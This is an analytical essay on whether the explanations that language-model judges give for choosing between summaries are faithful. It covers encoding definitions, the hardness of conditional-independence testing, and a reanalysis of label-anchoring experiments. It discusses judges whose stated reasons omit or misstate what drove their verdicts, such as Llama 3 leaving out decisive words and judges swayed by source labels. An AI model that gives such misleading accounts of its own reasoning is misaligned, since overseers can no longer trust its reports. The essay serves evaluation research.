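Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of the shortcut behind the one-pixel explanation. They distinguish which inputs an explanation selects from the values of those inputs. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of inputs helps predict the label even after the reader knows their values. In their example, a method explains diagnoses of pneumonia by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Neither value is related to pneumonia, but a reader can predict the diagnosis from which one the method shows.

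With y for the label and x_v for the values of the selected inputs v, an explanation that doesn't encode satisfies

Pr(y | x_v, the explanation selects v) = Pr(y | x_v).

This condition closely resembles equation 1, except that equation 1 conditions on all the evidence, while this one uses only the evidence that the explanation shows. The input fixes which features the method selects, so if Puli and colleagues had conditioned on the whole input, every explanation would pass and their definition would be useless.

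They define encoding for selected inputs and leave free-text explanations to future work. But the idea carries over to a judge. Let F stand for the facts about the texts that an explanation states, and require

Pr(r | F, e) = Pr(r | F).

The proof of the general result also works with F in place of X. When an explanation reveals the verdict, the new condition holds exactly when the stated facts determine the verdict, so the content of the reason now matters. In the 100 pairs above, "Summary 1 is better because it covers more" fails, since Summary 1 wins in only 80% of the cases where it covers more. "Summary 1 is better because it is longer" gives the true reason and passes.

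The new condition also detects some omissions. Suppose a judge compares summaries of news reports by coverage and summaries of stories by readability, with equal numbers of each, and that the two properties are unrelated. It explains a verdict by saying that Summary 1 covers more. From that fact alone, a reader would give Summary 1 a 0.75 probability of winning, because it wins every time the document is a news report and half the time when it is a story. But the judge cites coverage only for news reports, so the citation itself raises the probability to 1. The explanation omits that the type of document mattered. Adding "and the document is a news report" would make the stated facts enough on their own to predict the verdict. Equation 1 does not detect this omission because the texts already determine the verdict, and sufficiency does not detect it because a reader can infer the verdict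 from the explanation.

Puli and colleagues found omissions like this in a language model's explanations. They wrote film reviews that gave one adjective for the day and one for the film, followed by either an instruction to swap the adjectives or a sentence that left them unchanged. They asked Llama 3 to predict the sentiment and select the words that mattered, and explicitly told it to include every word its selection relied on. Despite this instruction, for more than 70% of the data it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The test used artificial reviews and only one model, and the explanations were selected words rather than free text.

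The empty sentence passes the condition on stated facts, because it states no facts and reveals nothing. Puli and colleagues face the same problem with a method that always selects the same inputs, since by their definition it never encodes. They therefore score explanations on how well the selected values predict the label and subtract a penalty for encoding. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, a colour determined which of two pictures supplied the label. An explanation that showed the relevant picture but left out the colour scored −0.87. One that always showed the same picture, even when the colour made it irrelevant, scored better, at −0.61. Someone trying to understand a decision might reasonably prefer the incomplete explanation to the uninformative one, so the size of the penalty is partly a choice about which fault is worse.

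The inconsistent judge's honest explanations fail again unless the condition includes the random seed. The condition also still concerns prediction, so it can't separate features that always occur together. If the longer summary covered more in all 100 pairs, the false appeal to coverage would predict the verdict perfectly, and Equation 1, sufficiency and the condition on stated facts would all hold. Finding out which feature the judge used would require changing a summary's length without changing its coverage.

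## Why the condition cannot be checked directly

Tapwal and colleagues never test equation 1. They call directly verifying it "challenging" and later call directly asserting faithfulness "intractable", in both cases because nobody can observe or control every evidential factor in X.

The published argument omits the following steps, but they are easy to supply. Equation 1 compares the probability of a verdict given the evidence with its probability given both the evidence and the explanation. To estimate either probability, an investigator needs cases with the same evidence. This requires either recording every evidential feature and matching cases on all of them, or keeping the evidence itself unchanged. To find out which features determined the verdict, as the verbal definition requires, the investigator also has to change features one at a time. Texts have no fixed list of features, so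 no record is certain to be complete, and one feature can rarely be changed without changing others.

Keeping the evidence unchanged is much easier than the rest of the check. Anyone can do it by showing the judge the same texts again, and Tapwal and colleagues' experiments depend on this. So whether the check is intractable depends on whether X, the evidence, means the whole text or a list of features.

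### Rerunning the judge on the same texts

If X is the whole text, the check is easy. The investigator runs the judge many times on one pair of summaries, records each verdict and some property of each explanation, and looks for an association. In the earlier example of 200 runs, the judge chose A in 82 of the 100 runs whose explanation contained "polished" and in 58 of the other 100, a gap of 24 percentage points. The investigator can run a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the verdicts at random among the explanations and recomputes the gap. If wording and verdict were unrelated, the real gap would look like a typical shuffled one. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gives a gap that large, so 200 runs on a single pair are enough to establish a violation.

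The investigator has to sort explanations into categories that can be counted, because two free-text explanations are seldom identical. A test for "polished" can miss an association with "thorough", but finer categories need more runs. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) gives the number of observations needed to distinguish zero mutual information from at least some minimum amount. With two verdicts and a small minimum, that number grows roughly as the three-quarter power of the number of kinds of explanation. Ten times as many kinds therefore need about 5.6 times as many runs, which is feasible for most judges.

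This version of the check is tractable, but its result does not show whether the stated reason is the real one. At temperature 0, with no cue changing, there is nothing to test. With sampling turned on, the outcome depends mostly on whether the verdict varies, because most explanations reveal the verdict.

### A feature missing from the list

Now suppose X is a list of the four properties that Tapwal and colleagues give as examples: length, fluency, coverage and factuality. Consider many pairs of summaries with identical scores on all four. The judge runs at temperature 0 and is given no labels. It chooses A exactly when A mentions a limitation stated in the source document. Call this feature U. It is present in half the pairs and is not in X. The judge always explains its choice accurately, writing that A is better because it mentions the limitation, or that B is better because A omits it.

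| Is U present? | Share of pairs | Verdict | Pr(A), given the list | Pr(A), given the list and the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 1 |
| no | 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 0 |

The explanation supplies one bit of information about the verdict, the most possible with two verdicts, so Equation 1 fails and the check flags a faithful explanation as unfaithful. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because nothing here is random. The check would return the same result if the judge had falsely credited every winner with better fluency, so it can't distinguish a faithful explanation from a false one.

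Adding U to the list makes Equation 1 hold, but the equation then also holds for the false appeal to fluency, because the list now fixes the verdict. For a judge that runs at temperature 0 without cues, any explanation passes if the list is complete and an honest one may fail if it isn't, so the investigator learns about the list rather than the explanation.

An incomplete list can also hide a real violation. Suppose a label appears on A in half the comparisons, and the judge writes "polished" whenever it sees the label. The label raises the probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.9 for technical documents and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 for literary ones. If both kinds are equally common and the list omits document type, the judge chooses A half the time whether or not the explanation contains "polished". Equation 1 then seems to hold, although the label changes the probability of choosing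 A in every comparison where it appears.

Even a feature on the list can distort the check if the investigator measures it badly. Suppose the judge always chooses the summary with fuller coverage and says so, and an automatic coverage score identifies the fuller summary 90% of the time. When the score favours A, the probability that the judge chooses A is 0.9, and the honest explanation changes it to 1 or 0. A score may also measure more than the feature it is named after. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem called concept leakage, where a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. A fluency score that partly tracks length would have the same defect.

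A researcher who builds artificial cases from a fixed set of factors can know that the list of factors is complete. Nobody can know this for ordinary summaries, so Tapwal and colleagues are right that this version of the check cannot be done on them.

### Changing one feature at a time

An investigator who tries to avoid the list by editing the texts and observing the verdict faces three difficulties. This is the "control" half of the argument.

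The features of a summary tend to change together. A more complete summary is usually longer, so a judge that rewards length and a judge that rewards completeness mostly agree. If the longer summary is also the more complete one in 98 of 100 pairs, only the other two pairs can distinguish the judges. Editing is meant to create more such pairs, but cutting words usually cuts content, and padding a summary with repetition makes it less concise as well as longer.

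Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how unintended changes in edited responses affect reward models, which score responses during training and are similar to judges. They asked a language model to reverse the sentiment of a response and change nothing else, and then to reverse it again. If only sentiment had changed, the second rewrite would have restored the original distribution of rewards, but it did not. One cause was that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever it had been told to change.

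Reber and colleagues' remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original. Both rewrites have had their typing errors corrected, so the corrections cancel. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the feature's average effect if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the feature in the reward model's score. The method is attractive here because it doesn't require a list of confounding features. But the first assumption fails for completeness, because adding or removing content also adds or removes words. The comparison therefore still mixes the effect of completeness with that of length.

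The second difficulty is interaction. Suppose a judge prefers A if A either states the document's conclusion or has a clear structure, and A does both. Removing the conclusion alone leaves the verdict unchanged, and so does muddling the structure alone. Someone who tested features singly would conclude that neither mattered. To find every interaction, the investigator has to try every combination. With n features that are each either left alone or altered, there are 2^n combinations:

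- 10 features give 1,024;
- 20 features give 1,048,576;
- 30 features give more than a billion.

At one second per run, checking 20 features takes about 12 days for a single pair of summaries. The same count arises in invariant prediction, a method for finding the causes of an outcome. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) describes the method as testing a conditional independence for every subset of the candidate causes.

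Assumptions can reduce the number of combinations to test. If no more than two features ever interact, 20 features require only 211 combinations: the unaltered text, 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes. That is practical, but the investigator would need some reason to believe the assumption holds for the particular judge.

The third difficulty is that edited texts may be unlike the judge's usual inputs. Madsen and colleagues make this criticism of methods that explain a prediction by blanking out or replacing parts of the input. If the model was never trained on inputs like the altered one, the change in its output reflects how it extrapolates and may have little to do with the missing part's role. They therefore count an explanation as faithful only relative to a set of interventions that the model's training supports. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is trained on text with masked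 words, so masked inputs are familiar to it. An ordinary judge has no comparable training on summaries cut to half their length with all their content kept.

Natural-sounding edits to a summary tend to change several features at once, while edits that change only one feature tend to produce strange text. An investigator can still report how the judge responds to a strange summary, but that response is weak evidence about why the judge chose the original.

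### A theorem about testing conditional independence

Even with a complete list and perfect measurements, Equation 1 would be hard to check, because it is a conditional independence and deciding from data whether one holds is itself a hard problem.

A test's level is the maximum rate at which it reports dependence when there is none, and its power is the rate at which it reports dependence when there is some. Shah and Peters consider a test that uses n independent observations of three variables, which here would be the verdict, the explanation and the evidence. They assume that the variables are numerical and that their joint distribution has a density. If the test has level at most α over all such distributions in which the first two variables are conditionally independent given the third, then its power is at most α against every such distribution in which they are not.

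With α at 0.05, such a test would detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time. An investigator could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. The result holds for every sample size, even when the variables are confined to a bounded range. Shah and Peters also show that some dependent distributions are well separated from every independent one, so the result can't be explained by dependent distributions always lying very close to independent ones.

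*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. C is a random number, and A and B are each its thirtieth decimal digit plus separate random noise. A and B are independent given C, because C contains the digit. But A and B look strongly related and C looks irrelevant to both, so only someone who knew to look at the thirtieth decimal place would discover this. For any test and any real conditional dependence, there is a conditionally independent case of this sort that the test can't distinguish from it. A test that always keeps false positives low therefore can't reliably detect the real dependence.

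The digit resembles the feature U. The evidence contains it, but in a form that nobody thought to measure.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a judge that reads text, because it requires continuous evidence. A text is a string of symbols from a finite set, and the same text can occur twice. The verdict and the explanation are discrete too, but that alone wouldn't stop the theorem from applying, because Shah and Peters note that only the evidence has to be continuous. If the evidence takes just two values, the investigator can run an ordinary independence test for each value and combine the results. The theorem becomes more relevant when the list consists of finely graded scores, such as a similarity between 0 and 1 computed to many decimal places.

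Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is also testable when researchers already know the distribution of one of the variables given the evidence. He et al. prove a narrower result for a test based on kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. Their test is valid and can detect real dependence if researchers know the distributions of both variables given the evidence. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) notes that researchers usually have to approximate such distributions, which introduces error. With a judge, they can instead sample verdicts by rerunning it on a fixed pair of texts, but this gives the right distribution only if X is the whole text. If X is a feature list, the probability of a verdict is an average over all the texts that share those features. To sample from it, the investigator would need new texts with the same scores, because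 rerunning the judge on one pair keeps U fixed along with everything else.

### Too many kinds of evidence and too few repeats

Discrete evidence does not meet the theorem's assumption, but the underlying difficulty remains. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) show in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that this difficulty depends on how often the same evidence recurs. Their test works like the earlier permutation test, except that it shuffles verdicts only among comparisons with the same evidence. If a set of scores occurs only once, its verdict cannot be shuffled with any other.

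They also prove a limit on any test that controls its false alarms for all discrete evidence. With n comparisons,

power ≤ αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J,

where J is any whole number of at least n(n − 1), and ρ is the probability that J random draws of the evidence are all different. When repeats are very rare, ρ is close to 1 and the limit is close to α. Suppose the list has nine features and the investigator scores each from 0 to 5 on both summaries. That makes 6^18 possible score profiles, or about 10^14. If the profiles are equally likely, then for 100 comparisons and α = 0.05, setting J to 990,000 limits the power to about 6.5%. The test is almost useless even though the list is short and every score is a whole number.

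With fewer features the test becomes possible, but it needs a lot of data. Canonne, Kane and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, found how the required number of observations grows when two variables have two values each and the evidence has m values. A judge fits this setting if it must choose A or B and the investigator codes each explanation as containing a certain word or not. To be right with probability at least 2/3, a test needs a number of observations proportional to

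max(m^(1/2)/ε², min(m^(7/8)/ε, m^(6/7)/ε^(8/7))).

Here ε is the size of the violation, measured as the distance to the nearest conditionally independent distribution. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The following figures use ε = 0.1 and omit the constant of proportionality, which the theorem doesn't specify, so only their growth is meaningful.

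| Criteria scored 0 to 5 on both summaries | Possible profiles | Comparisons, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 1,679,616 | 2,800,000 |

Tapwal and colleagues use four criteria, each scored from 0 to 5, in one of their judging prompts. With 500 comparisons and equally likely profiles, the chance that any two comparisons share a profile is only about 7%. Canonne and colleagues' method can use a profile only if it is observed at least four times. Drawing finer distinctions among explanations further increases the number of comparisons needed. When all three variables have m values, that number grows at least as fast as m^(7/4).

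These are worst-case results. Real summaries cluster around a few common profiles, so repeats are more frequent than the calculation assumes and some violations are easier to find. But the common tests are unreliable when categories far outnumber observations. In *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) warn that the chi-squared test and the G-test may not keep to their stated significance level in this setting, and prove that both have needlessly low power.

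The usual response to sparse data is to group similar profiles into bins and treat each bin as a single value. This assumes smoothness, meaning that the chances of each verdict and each explanation change little within a bin. The 2021 paper shows that bins should be narrower when there is more data, because a larger sample reveals smaller differences within a bin, but that narrower bins contain fewer observations and so reduce power. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, uses the data to choose the bins but still relies on smoothness to limit false alarms.

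The assumption is doubtful for judges, because adding one "not" can make an accurate summary false while barely changing most measures of similarity. Binning also reintroduces the problem of a missing feature, because it ignores small differences within a bin. If a bin contains every pair whose coverage scores are nearly equal, and the judge chooses the slightly fuller summary and says so, the honest explanation perfectly predicts the verdict within that bin.

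### What partial checks can establish

Shah and Peters offer a more modest test, the generalised covariance measure. To apply it to a judge, an investigator would use the listed features to predict the verdict and, separately, a coded property of the explanation, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test's false-alarm rate approaches the stated level as data accumulate, provided the predictions are good enough. Roughly, the product of the two mean squared errors in the estimated averages has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. This leaves the investigator better off, because they can at least examine how well a prediction method works.

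However, the test misses some violations because, as He and colleagues point out, it averages dependence over all the evidence. In the example with technical and literary documents, "polished" goes with A in one half and with B in the other, so the average is zero and the test detects nothing, even when document type is on the list. A weighted version can detect this pattern with suitably chosen weights. More flexible kernel tests check for many patterns at once, but they have a reputation for raising too many false alarms, which He and colleagues trace to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the evidence. Such errors would make honest explanations look unfaithful if these tests were applied to judges.

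If a well-run test finds a violation, the explanation carries information about the verdict that the recorded features do not. The extra information may come from a label, a missing feature, a badly measured one, or the judge's randomness. The investigator can narrow this down by reading the explanations in cases where the listed features predict the verdict poorly. If those explanations keep mentioning the omitted limitation, the investigator can add it to the list and repeat the test to see whether it accounts for the violation. It would also help to report how well the listed features predict verdicts. Madsen and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model similarly requires reporting how much of each prediction the named concepts leave unexplained.

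Seyfried and colleagues' tests can distinguish no violation from one above a chosen minimum size, but they may give either result for a smaller violation. A pass therefore rules out only violations above that minimum, and only for one feature list and one way of coding explanations. Even a perfect pass with a complete feature list wouldn't establish faithfulness, because the judge that chooses the longer summary and cites its coverage as the reason would also pass.

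## Cue invariance as a testable substitute

An investigator who can't list everything in a text can still decide what to print beside it. Tapwal and colleagues build their experiments on this. They keep the texts fixed, change the cues shown with them, and record whether the judge's output changes. A judge is cue-invariant if it meets two conditions, their equations 3 and 4:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

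E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

C stands for the cues, such as source labels or badges. Equation 3 requires the probability of each verdict to stay the same whatever the cues are. In equation 4, E means an average, and φ is any numerical property of an explanation, such as its length or how often it praises the writing. Equation 4 requires the average of φ to stay the same whatever the cues are. Tapwal and colleagues call a failure of equation 3 outcome anchoring and a failure of equation 4 rationale anchoring.

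Cue invariance is attractive because the experimenter controls C completely. A label is a few words in a prompt, and replacing it leaves the summaries unchanged. The experimenter can therefore compare two proportions without matching cases on their evidence or modeling how the verdict depends on that evidence.

Tests for cue invariance are still incomplete, because nobody can list all the possible cues. A judge that ignores source labels may respond to a file name, a date or the order of the summaries. One clear failure is enough to show that a judge isn't cue-invariant, but passing is evidence only about the cues tested.

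Equation 3 also uses ordinary conditional probabilities, although the argument for it is about intervening to set the cues. This makes no difference in an experiment that assigns cues at random. But the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues is a stronger condition, since it requires each verdict to stay the same when the cues change. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that conditional independence implies nothing about how nearly a predictor meets this stronger condition. If X is a list of features, a label could change individual verdicts and equation 3 would still hold, provided the changes cancelled among texts with the same scores, as they did for the technical and literary documents.

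### How cue invariance relates to equation 1

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a label raises a judge's probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.9, but the judge always writes the same empty sentence. The sentence carries no information, so equation 1 holds but equation 3 fails.

A judge that ignores labels, samples its verdict and names the winner in its explanation satisfies equations 3 and 4. It violates equation 1, as the inconsistent judge did, because the explanation reveals a verdict that the texts do not determine.

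| Judge | Equation 1 | Equation 3 | Equation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| swayed by a label, always writes the same sentence | holds | fails | holds |
| ignores labels, samples its verdict, names the winner | fails | holds | holds |
| always chooses the longer summary, credits its coverage | holds | holds | holds |

The conditions are closer in the experiments than this table suggests. At temperature 0, with the summaries in a fixed order and explanations that reveal the winner, equations 1 and 3 require the same thing for the cues tested, so testing equation 3 instead loses very little. Neither equation tests the stated reason, as the judge in the last row shows.

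Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for reliable explanations. The judge in the last row shows that it isn't sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on what makes an explanation reliable. If a faithful explanation may cite only evidence, a judge swayed by a label can't give one, so equation 3 is necessary. But a judge could state in its explanation that the label swayed it. It would then report its decision accurately while failing both equations, and the disclosure would count in its favour under the disclosure account. Equation 4 is harder to defend as a strict requirement, because φ can be anything measurable, including wording, and a label could change "covers more" to "is more complete" without changing the reason.

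### Five ways of labelling the same pair

The experiment uses documents of 500 to 1,200 tokens on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. The judges are five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. All run at temperature 0, and each makes 1,000 comparisons per condition.

Tapwal and colleagues first compared a language model's summaries with those of four extractive programs. The judges almost always preferred the language model's, by 1000 to 0 in most cases and 970 to 30 in the closest, so labels could hardly raise its share. For most of the experiments, they therefore had one language model write both summaries. Two people checked 100 of these pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The instructions may have contributed to the ties by asking for 500-word summaries. The shortest documents are only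 about 375 words long, at the usual rate of three words to four tokens, so both summaries could include nearly everything.

The judges saw each pair in five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: Summary 1 carries a language-model label and Summary 2 an extractive one.
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry badges that look credible but convey nothing about quality.
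- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict under the Flip labels, then sees the Truth labels and may revise it.

A language model wrote both summaries, so the "true" label on Summary 2 is wrong. Truth and Flip each have one correct label and one incorrect one, and differ only in which summary gets each label, so they are a cleaner test than their names suggest. If the judges favour whichever summary carries the language-model label, Flip should roughly reverse the results of Truth.

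### What happened to the verdicts

The judges declared no ties in any of these conditions when the prompt asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 1,000, in which each judge chose Summary 1.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
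| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1000 | 1000 | 920 |

Gemma's split on identical texts went from 540:460 without labels to 1000:0 with the Truth labels. Equation 3 clearly fails for all five judges. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the smallest shift under Truth is 29 percentage points, and the sampling error on a share of 1,000 comparisons is about plus or minus three.

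The reason it fails is less clear. Flip should have moved verdicts toward Summary 2, but every judge still chose Summary 1 more often than it did without labels. Swapping the labels changed the result by 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and none for the other three. Averaging Truth and Flip roughly cancels the effect of which summary has which label, and that average is 29 to 49 points above Blind. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from the presence of labels rather than their content. The placebo badges had effects of similar size, though Qwen moved 23 points the other way. An effect of content could be hidden for Mistral and Zephyr, which had reached 1000:0 and couldn't go higher, but Qwen had room to move and gave 750:250 under both arrangements.

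One possible cause is that any text added beside the summaries makes these small models favour the first one. Tapwal and colleagues say they randomized presentation order, which should cancel this preference if each summary keeps its number wherever it appears, but not if "Summary 1" always means the summary shown first.

The counts may instead follow the labels, with "1" meaning a win for whichever summary carried the language-model label. Gemma would then have chosen that summary 1,000 times under Truth and 800 times under Flip, and the label's content would explain most of the result. According to the appendix, the direct-verdict judges under Flip "continue to favor the label-indicated side", whereas the main text treats Summary 2 as the favoured side and reports almost no anchoring. The numbering of the candidates also stays fixed, according to the appendix, which supports the first reading.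 Only the raw outputs could show which reading is correct.

A further test presented two copies of the same summary under different labels. The judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons, and the rest split almost evenly (6 to 7 for Gemma). Tapwal and colleagues take this result as support for their interpretation, but it also limits that interpretation, because labels changed hundreds of verdicts when the texts differed slightly and almost none when they were identical. The paper doesn't specify which judging prompt this test used, so part of the contrast may come from the prompt.

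### Ratios, shifts and revisions

Tapwal and colleagues summarize these verdicts with several measures:

- The equality detection rate is the share of equivalent pairs that a judge calls ties when it sees no labels.
- Neutrality deviation measures how far the blind verdicts are from an even split. It is |2p − 1| × (1 − t), where p is Summary 1's share of the verdicts that aren't ties and t is the share of ties.
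- The label-directed shift is the increase, relative to Blind, in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours. It is zero if that share falls.
- The anchoring ratio divides the label-directed shift by the sum of all increases, whether toward the favoured summary, toward the other one, or into ties.
- The revision rate is the share of verdicts that change after the reveal.

The anchoring ratio is easy to misread because it ignores the size of the movement. When a judge never declares a tie, any gain for one summary is a loss for the other, so the ratio is practically always 0 or 1. A single changed verdict in 1,000 gives nearly the same ratio as Gemma's 460 changed verdicts. With ties, the ratio can take values in between, but it still ignores size. Under evidence-locked judging it reached 0.77 for Qwen, from shifts of 0.010 toward the favoured summary and 0.003 toward the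 other, or 10 comparisons against 3, which could easily be chance. The label-directed shift, which the paper also reports, is far more informative.

Both measures compare totals, so they miss changes that cancel out. If a label moved 200 verdicts toward Summary 1 and 200 others toward Summary 2, both shares would stay the same, so the measured shift would be zero. When X is the whole text, equation 3 applies to each pair of texts separately, so testing it requires comparing the verdicts on the same pair with and without the label.

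The revision rate does compare verdicts pair by pair, and its results are strange. After the reveal, the direct-verdict judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Mistral had chosen Summary 1 every time, both under Flip and when it saw the Truth labels from the start. If the reveal simply made it judge by the Truth labels, it should have changed no verdicts, but it changed 76%. The other four judges also changed more verdicts than this explanation allows. Their Flip and Truth verdicts could differ on at most 20% of documents for Gemma, 38% for Llama, 50% for Qwen and none for Zephyr, even if every minority verdict in the two conditions fell on a different document.

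Something in the second turn besides the labels must therefore affect the verdict. A judge told that its labels were wrong may infer that it should change its answer. A control that repeated the original labels and asked for a second verdict would show how much revision the request alone produces.

Some of the reported figures also don't match the counts. The paper reports Gemma's shift under Truth as 0.509, but a change from 540 to 1,000 gives 0.460. It reports Gemma's neutrality deviation as 0.018, but a 540:460 split gives 0.080. Both reported figures would be correct for a blind split of 491:509, so the paper may combine two versions of the data. Under Placebo, it lists shifts for Llama of 0.180 toward Summary 1 and 0.084 toward Summary 2, which can't both occur without ties. It also lists a shift of 0.270 into ties for Qwen, whose counts contain no ties. These errors don't affect the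 main finding that labels changed many verdicts, but they make the smaller differences between judges unreliable.

### What happened to the explanations

When a label changes the verdict, the explanation changes too, because it has to justify a different summary. Tapwal and colleagues therefore measure explanations only where the verdict under labels matches the blind verdict. They use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

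Explanation drift is the distance between the blind and labelled explanations, calculated as (1 − cosine)/2. It is 0 when the explanations' vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Label alignment compares an explanation with short descriptions of the two labels. It is 1 if the explanation is closer to the description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to the other, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both.

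Tapwal and colleagues report drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and describe it as substantial rewriting. Under the stated formula, those values require cosines of −0.5 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not have a cosine that negative, since even unrelated texts rarely do. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the cosine between unrelated texts at 0.4 to 0.7 for embeddings from the BERT family of models, which would be a drift of 0.15 to 0.30. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) found no negative cosine between the averaged embeddings of any two documents it compared, which would limit drift to 0.5.

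A cosine of −0.5 isn't impossible, since embedding models differ and the paper doesn't name the one it used, but the reported figure is more likely something other than the average drift. Tapwal and colleagues also define the share of explanations whose drift exceeds a threshold, and 75% to 81% would be plausible for that share. Their later tests on writing style report a drift of 0.13 to 0.18 for the same prompt, or cosines of 0.64 to 0.74, as one would expect from two versions of a short explanation.

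Label alignment was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the others. The paper treats the higher scores as evidence of alignment, but a score of 0.43 means that most of Mistral's explanations were closer to the label that wasn't favoured, or tied. More importantly, equation 4 is about how explanations change when the judge sees a label, and these scores don't measure that change. An explanation that praises fluent writing may resemble a description of a language model's output whether or not the judge saw a label. To test equation 4, Tapwal and colleagues would need to score the blind explanations in the same way and compare the averages.

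### How much would have changed anyway

Judges sometimes change their output for reasons unrelated to the cue being tested, so an experimenter has to know how often this happens before attributing a change to the cue. This rate is called the noise floor. Tapwal and colleagues don't measure it, and they acknowledge that they report neither confidence intervals nor results from several random seeds.

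Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same inputs at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, but the highest rate in the study was 9.7%. On items where the main judge's verdict ever varied, its flip rate was about 40%. Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause, but used a cloud service, where a model's calculations may depend on which other requests it is processing. Tapwal and colleagues ran their models on their own machines, which may give more consistent output, but nearly all of their pairs were close calls.

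A harmless change in the prompt probably adds more noise than repeating the same prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two judges a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared rewording with repetition on tasks where models call software tools. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation was about 58 times as large with rewording as with repetition. Adding a label also changes the prompt's wording, so repeating the blind prompt would set the noise floor too low. A better control would add text of the same length as the label that no one could mistake for information about quality.

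Noise alone is unlikely to explain the changes in the direct verdicts, because random flips on close pairs would go both ways, and all 460 of Gemma's changes went toward Summary 1. Explanation drift has no direction and can't be negative, so any rewording increases it. Without a noise floor for comparison, a drift of 0.15 could be ordinary.

*Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of bias in medical decisions by language models, measures the floor directly. One model disagreed with itself in 22 of 960 comparisons at temperature 0, a rate of 0.023. In a smaller set of cases, the rate was 0.100 at temperature 1.0 and 0.024 at temperature 0. An investigator can then test whether changing a patient's description produces more disagreement than the floor, and could run the same test by changing the labels on summaries.

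### Labels and other cues in larger judges

Other experiments show that a label's content can matter. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7, with each selection labelled as either the judge's own or another language model's. Half the labels were true. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had actually made them, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. Both conditions had a label, so the presence of a label can't explain the gap between them.

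In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) swapped labels between two texts, as Flip does. GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to a factual question 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The verdict shift rate, which is the change in how often a candidate wins when the labels are swapped, was therefore 30 percentage points. In Tapwal's experiment, the corresponding change was zero for Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr.

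The verdict shift rate can miss a label's effect if the effect is the same whichever story carries the label. The selection rates in Marioriyad and colleagues' appendix include an example. When one story was labelled "human" and the other "unknown", Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story 85% of the time with the labels in one order and 79% in the other, an average of 82%. When "language model" replaced "human", the rates were 58% and 53%, an average of 55.5%. Swapping the labels changed the rate by only 5 or 6 points, but replacing "human" with "language model" lowered it by about 26 points in either order. With 100 pairs per condition, this drop is too large to be sampling error. An experiment therefore needs both a label swap and an unlabelled baseline to detect both kinds of effect.

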